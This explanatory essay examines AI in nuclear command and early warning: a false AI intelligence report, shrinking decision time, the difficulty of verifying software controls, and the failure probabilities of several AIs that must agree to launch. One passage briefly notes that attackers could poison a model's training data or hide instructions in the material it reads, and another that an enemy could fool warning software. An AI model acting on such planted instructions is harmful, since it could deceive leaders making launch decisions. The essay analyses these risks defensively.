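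People did catch the error about the ship, which supporters of human control can count as a success. But they caught it very late, and the check worked because someone had time for a second look. It also seems to have depended on individual initiative. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials told CNN that the government had no single set of standards for verifying AI output. A source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. Several others thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

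A false report of this kind could influence a launch decision without affecting the warning system. Officials have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a severe crisis than on a quiet day. If an intelligence report wrongly convinced them that they were in such a crisis, they might believe an alarm they would otherwise have dismissed. This could happen even if every sensor and every rule about AI in nuclear command worked as intended, because the false report would have come through ordinary intelligence channels.

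### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Some analysts doubt that presidents would defer to AI on whether to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement. The commentary says leaders wouldn't let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on nuclear war. It adds that voters would object too, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

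This is a good reason to expect presidents to keep launch authority, but they would still rely on filtered information. Even a president who trusts only his own judgement depends on others to tell him whether missiles are coming. The commentator also notes that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials considered many of the most dangerous options in the first days, and had time to reject them. If software supplies the first description of an attack, it could strongly influence a president who would never knowingly let it make the decision.

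A better reply is that AI could give the president more time. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could process large amounts of satellite, radar and other data, giving decision-makers more time to respond. On Blair's timeline, the president begins to deliberate about nine minutes after the satellites detect the launch. If software cut three minutes from the assessment and briefing, the president would have ten minutes to think instead of seven.

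This gain is limited because software can't make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner. The president would have only satellite evidence during the extra three minutes. Faster processing also helps only if a government uses the time to think, and the government could choose to launch sooner instead.

AI is also helping to build weapons that shorten warning times. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and responding at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI in their steering and navigation, can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. That could cut the window to less than ten minutes, and faster processing is unlikely to make up for the lost time.

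Political leaders would still have final responsibility, but that wouldn't give them better information during an attack. It is more useful in peacetime, when a president can ask to see what the warning display would show him and which parts of it come from AI. He can also insist that an officer with access to the unprocessed data speak at every briefing.

### AI in nuclear command today

Little is publicly known about how NC3 already uses AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes "simpler forms of AI" in areas including early-warning sensors, and says decision-support tools may follow. It doesn't identify the sensors, and "simpler" could mean anything from an old pattern-matching program to a small neural network. In 2024 General Cotton of Strategic Command said the command was exploring every possible technology for modernising NC3. He also wanted research into the chains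 of failure that AI might introduce.

Two years later, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattacks, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This seems to conflict with the March 2026 statement by the head of Strategic Command that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Both may be right, because much of the command's work is planning and analysis outside the warning and launch systems.

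Even less is public about other countries. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military published. The study found none that involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of restraint, but a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

### Which safeguards would help

A government could limit AI in warning systems by letting it cast doubt on an alarm but never raise the official level of confidence that an attack is real. The AI could then help by recognising that sunlight on clouds had set off an alarm, and if it mistook clouds for missiles, that error would do no harm by itself. This limit would slow the recognition of some real attacks, a delay that a country with missile submarines at sea could tolerate better than one whose weapons might not survive an attack. An enemy could also try to trick the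 software into casting doubt on a real attack, so officers would still need to see the sensor readings for themselves.

Labels would be cheaper and would also cover intelligence from outside NC3. If the rules had required reports to state which findings came from AI and what evidence supported them, officials might have questioned the finding about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. No standard can ensure, as the senators want, that intelligence reports contain no AI-generated errors, but with labels readers would at least know where to look for them.

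Separate networks can contain an error or an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that attackers could corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in the material it reads. If the AI's network could receive sensor data but send nothing to the computers that transmit launch orders, an attacker who hijacked the AI couldn't launch a missile. But the attacker could still deceive the president, who can order a launch. A second display that took its data directly from the sensors, without AI, would help protect the president's decision if someone looked at it. Separation is also hard to maintain, as OpenAI found with its agents in July 2026.

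Training may need to be thorough to do any good. Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI, so a one-hour course could conceivably make officers worse, though the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. Drills with deliberate errors seem more promising. If the software gave a wrong answer in one in five exercises, officers would have a reason to keep checking it. The drills would have to run on separate computers, because a simulated attack reached live warning screens in 1979.

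The Federation of American Scientists memo also proposes a joint risk assessment. Strategic Command, several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains US warheads would agree on how to test AI before it entered nuclear systems. They would measure how often a model invents facts, stage cyberattacks on it, and watch operators use it while they were tired, distracted or under pressure. Testing the operators is especially valuable because testing the software alone wouldn't show that people had stopped checking it. These agencies all belong to one government, but rival governments could compare the types of failure they had found without describing their own systems, perhaps in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen.

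US policy has been moving towards faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to make it available to roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Ynetnews. The senators complain that the strategy treats safety requirements as obstacles. They also criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which set rules for AI in national security.

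More time to decide would make every other check work better. Officers could phone a radar station, and advisers could ask who had written a report. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that arms control focus on hypersonic weapons and other weapons that leave less time to deliberate, rather than on the possibility of an AI launching a strike.

### Why software promises are hard to verify

Another advantage of missile limits is that other countries can verify them. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can count launchers. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

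Suppose Russia let American inspectors read its launch software, and they found that it required an officer's approval. The Russians could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a program that changes if anyone alters the program, might help. It could show that one computer was still running the version the inspectors read, but it couldn't rule out a second computer in another bunker.

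Inspectors also learn less from reading a program when part of it is an AI model, because they can't tell from the model's weights how it will assess a strange radar echo. They would have to test it on many cases, which could teach them how to fool it. The model's owner would probably refuse to allow such tests, for the same reason that Pakistan is wary of disclosure.

Even perfect access to the software wouldn't show inspectors how people use it, which is the most important part. Inspectors could confirm that an officer sits at a screen and has to press a button, but not that the officer would refuse to press it. They might learn more by watching an exercise in which the software gives a false warning and the officers have to find the mistake. Physical devices are easier to check. For example, a government could demonstrate that a missile won't launch until two people turn their keys, though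 it might still have an automatic system elsewhere.

Each country has its own reason to keep human checks, because a government that removes them may start a nuclear war by mistake and suffer the retaliation. Countries therefore don't have to rely entirely on inspections. A promise to keep human checks is easier to believe from a country that can safely wait than from one that expects to lose its leaders and most of its weapons in the first few minutes of an attack.

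## Whether several AI systems could replace the human decision

If independent checks make dangerous systems safer, a government could let several AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and require all of them to agree before a launch. One might read satellite data, another radar data and another intelligence reports, and each could come from a different developer. No single fault could then start a war, whereas a president's mistake could, because nobody can overrule the president. Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand would work partly like this, since several algorithms would have to agree on what the sensors showed. Anyone who trusts competing AI systems to restrain one another elsewhere needs a reason not to trust them with nuclear launch decisions.

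### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the basic problem of nuclear command the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. These demands conflict because almost any safeguard against an unauthorized launch can also block an authorized one.

Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* gives an example from the late 1950s. Engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to fit missile warheads with devices that would block the arming signal until they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable.

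Letting AI systems order a launch would help with "always", because they could retaliate after the president was dead. Whether it would also satisfy "never" depends on how often they would all detect an attack that wasn't happening.

### Three systems that must agree

Suppose that three AI systems must all confirm an attack before any missile launches. In an ambiguous event, such as sunlight on clouds or an unexpected rocket test, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly confirming an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is:

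0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

If ten such events happened each year, there would be 500 in 50 years, and the chance that any of them led to a mistaken launch would be one in two million. Few people would claim that a president would be as unlikely to launch by mistake.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each system's errors have a cause that all three share. By the beta-factor model, the chance that all three are wrong becomes:

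0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)³ ≈ 0.0001

This is one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the earlier figure. Over 500 events, the chance of a mistaken launch is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Requiring agreement also makes it harder to respond to a real attack. If each of the three systems misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and the misses are independent, at least one system will block retaliation in about 14 per cent of real attacks (1 − 0.95³). The table compares this rule with two others, using the same invented figures.

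| Systems that must confirm an attack | Mistaken launch within 50 years, independent errors | Mistaken launch within 50 years, 10% of errors shared | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 39% | 39% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.15% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.00005% | 4.9% | 14% |

Once the systems share some errors, requiring all three to agree instead of two barely reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, and it misses far more real attacks. A sensible designer would therefore require only two to agree, but would still face a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Adding more systems wouldn't help. If ten had to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch would still be 4.9 per cent, and they would miss 40 per cent of real attacks.

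A person could reduce the risk more than another AI could, as long as the person's mistakes had different causes from the AIs' mistakes. If an officer accepted only one in ten of the false alarms that fooled all three systems, the 50-year risk would fall from 4.9 to 0.5 per cent. If automation bias led the officer to accept nine in ten, the risk would fall only to 4.4 per cent.

A country with missile submarines at sea could tolerate missing 14 per cent of attacks, but it has little need to automate the decision. The countries with the most reason to automate it would be least able to tolerate missed attacks.

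### Why the multiplication works inside a warhead

Engineers already multiply small probabilities when they design safety systems for nuclear warheads. Under US criteria from 1968, the chance that faulty components detonate a warhead must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. It is hard to show that a single device is that reliable, so engineers combine several safety subsystems. If three subsystems each fail at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together at most once in a billion times.

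A 1961 accident shows how this reasoning can go wrong. A B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Weaver, one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a simple low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion, and switches of that kind had been in the wrong position on other flights.

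Modern warheads have better protection. The switch that lets the arming signal through responds only to a complex pattern that a fire, a crash or stray electricity is extremely unlikely to reproduce. Certain essential parts melt early in a fire, disabling the weapon before its barriers fail. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, advises engineers to make safeguards work in different ways, at different times and on different sides of a physical barrier. Even then, he warns, a claim that the safeguards are independent is a matter of judgement when there is little data.

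An attack appears as heat, radar echoes and intelligence reports, but clouds, research rockets or hackers can produce some of the same evidence. The devices that Sandia's engineers wanted in the 1950s had a similar weakness. A sensor that detects a bomb falling can't distinguish a deliberate drop from a fall out of a damaged aircraft.

Warhead safety also relies on people to supply the pattern. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) calls for at least two separate human actions and says that no machine should store the pattern or be able to work it out beforehand. AI systems with launch authority would need that ability, and giving it to them would remove a safeguard that now distinguishes a deliberate launch from a malfunction.

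### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his account of three ways redundancy can backfire.

An added component can itself cause everything to fail. Sagan uses the example of aircraft engines, and assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine had a 1 per cent chance of failing on a flight (far higher than in reality), a plane with one engine would lose all power on 1 per cent of flights. With two engines this would fall to 0.8 per cent, but with three it would rise to 1.2 per cent. Boeing used a similar analysis when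 it chose two engines for the 777. An extra AI in a launch system might likewise give hackers another way in, or pass false data to the other systems. The beta-factor calculation leaves out this danger, which grows with every system added.

Sagan also describes "social shirking", in which people become less careful because they expect others to catch any mistakes. Brewer's 2009 guidance warns that people who check someone else's work are much more likely to make errors than the person who did it, because they don't expect to find much wrong. If three AI systems had to agree, each developer might test its own system less thoroughly, relying on the other two.

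Finally, safeguards can encourage people to take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber ring that sealed a joint. Thiokol's four senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring. The cold affected both rings, and the shuttle Challenger exploded. Others have attributed the launch decision to political pressure or NASA's rules for accepting risk. A government that trusted three AI systems might similarly keep more missiles ready to fire, or give its officers less time to object.

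In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replies that nobody has measured how strong these effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so a force of six is useless. Bunn shows that if each new guard instead made the others 5 per cent less effective than before, a larger force would soon be almost perfect. More guards also make a two-person rule possible. He wants sites to collect evidence from mock attacks. Exercises could likewise show whether officers and developers become careless when several AIs check the same alarm. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to test extra safeguards, but not to reject them all.

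A further problem is that parts which all work correctly can still form an unsafe system, as Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Testing each AI separately would miss this. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still descending.

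Something similar could happen with three AIs that never communicate. Suppose one of them raises a false alarm about a possible attack, and the government sends its bombers into the air as a precaution. The rival country sees this and readies its own missiles. The other two AIs correctly detect those preparations and treat them as evidence of an attack, so all three now agree only because of the first one's false alarm.

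Leveson concludes that AI should have no place in nuclear command because nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but that alone doesn't show that it meets her standard.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging nuclear command systems by how likely they are to cause an accidental launch, whether or not a person is in the loop. Governments would agree on a maximum acceptable probability, for example one in 10 million per year. The idea comes from nuclear power, where the US regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

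Engineers would estimate the probability with an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose that once a year an AI reports a serious threat that doesn't exist. Other systems fail to correct the error 1 time in 100, officers then fail to notice it 1 time in 100, and leaders act on it 1 time in 10. The risk from this one cause would be 1 in 100,000 per year, or 100 times the limit. Engineers would repeat this for every other cause they could identify and add up the results. The figure for the officers must describe how often they miss errors that the other systems also missed, which are likely to be the hardest to spot.

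The three AIs in the earlier example would fail this test. Ten ambiguous events a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch, give a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 10,000 times the limit. For the systems to meet the limit, no more than about 1 in 100,000 of their errors could be shared. Littlewood reported a shared fraction of between 7 and 40 per cent for physical equipment.

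Testing for such rare failures normally takes far too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. If only one copy were tested, the first failure would take over a million years to appear. But they make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. A launch system might qualify. If it faced ten ambiguous events a year, the limit would allow one mistaken launch per 100 million events. About 300 million trials without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system met this limit, and at ten trials a second they would take about a year.

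Making the trials realistic is harder, as with any simulated crisis. Leveson also objects to calculating probabilities for software at all, because software doesn't fail at random as worn-out equipment does. Butler and Finelli answer that a program is either right or wrong about a given input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. That is reasonable when the inputs come from clouds and stray rockets, but not when an enemy is searching for an input that will fool the system.

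The history of warhead safety also suggests that a numerical limit isn't enough. In the 1950s, a Defense Department study recommended a limit on accidental nuclear explosions of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s it was still unclear whether such figures applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Sandia's safety engineers found there had been too few accidents to calculate a meaningful probability. They made progress by studying how parts behaved in fires and crashes, and designing weapons that would fail safely. Nobody yet understands in comparable detail how AI models fail.

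Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to estimate with confidence, or too high even at its lowest. They think trying to estimate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promising human control isn't enough. The limit would be most useful for rejecting designs, since a system whose risk exceeds it even on optimistic assumptions is clearly too dangerous. An estimate below the limit would be much weaker evidence that a system is safe, and a government might use it to justify removing people from the decision.

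### Using several AIs to question an alarm

Having several AI systems would be more useful if they could only cast doubt on an alarm, never confirm one. Suppose that each of three systems recognises 80 per cent of false alarms, and that 10 per cent of their failures have a shared cause. The chance that none of them objects to a false alarm is:

0.1 × 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2)³ ≈ 2.6 per cent

At least one system would therefore warn officers in about 97 per cent of false alarms. If each system also wrongly doubted 5 per cent of real attacks, at least one would object to about 14 per cent of them. This is the same figure as before, but an officer would now respond to the objection by phoning a radar station, whereas before the objection would have blocked retaliation.

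Each objection should include something an officer can check, such as the angle of the sun or a rocket launch that another country has announced. Officers should never treat the absence of an objection as confirmation of an attack, because the AIs may all have made the same mistake. That rule may be hard to follow, since after years of useful warnings officers could easily start to take silence as a sign that an alarm is real, which would be another case of overcompensation.

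### No second chance after a launch

Competing AI systems don't have to prevent every mistake if they can contain the damage afterwards, but they would have almost no chance of containing the damage from a mistaken nuclear launch. Other AIs could shut down the system that ordered the launch, but this would not stop the missile. Leveson treats intervening after a launch as a separate engineering problem, missile defence. Even if an interceptor destroyed the missile, the target country might already have detected the launch and fired back.
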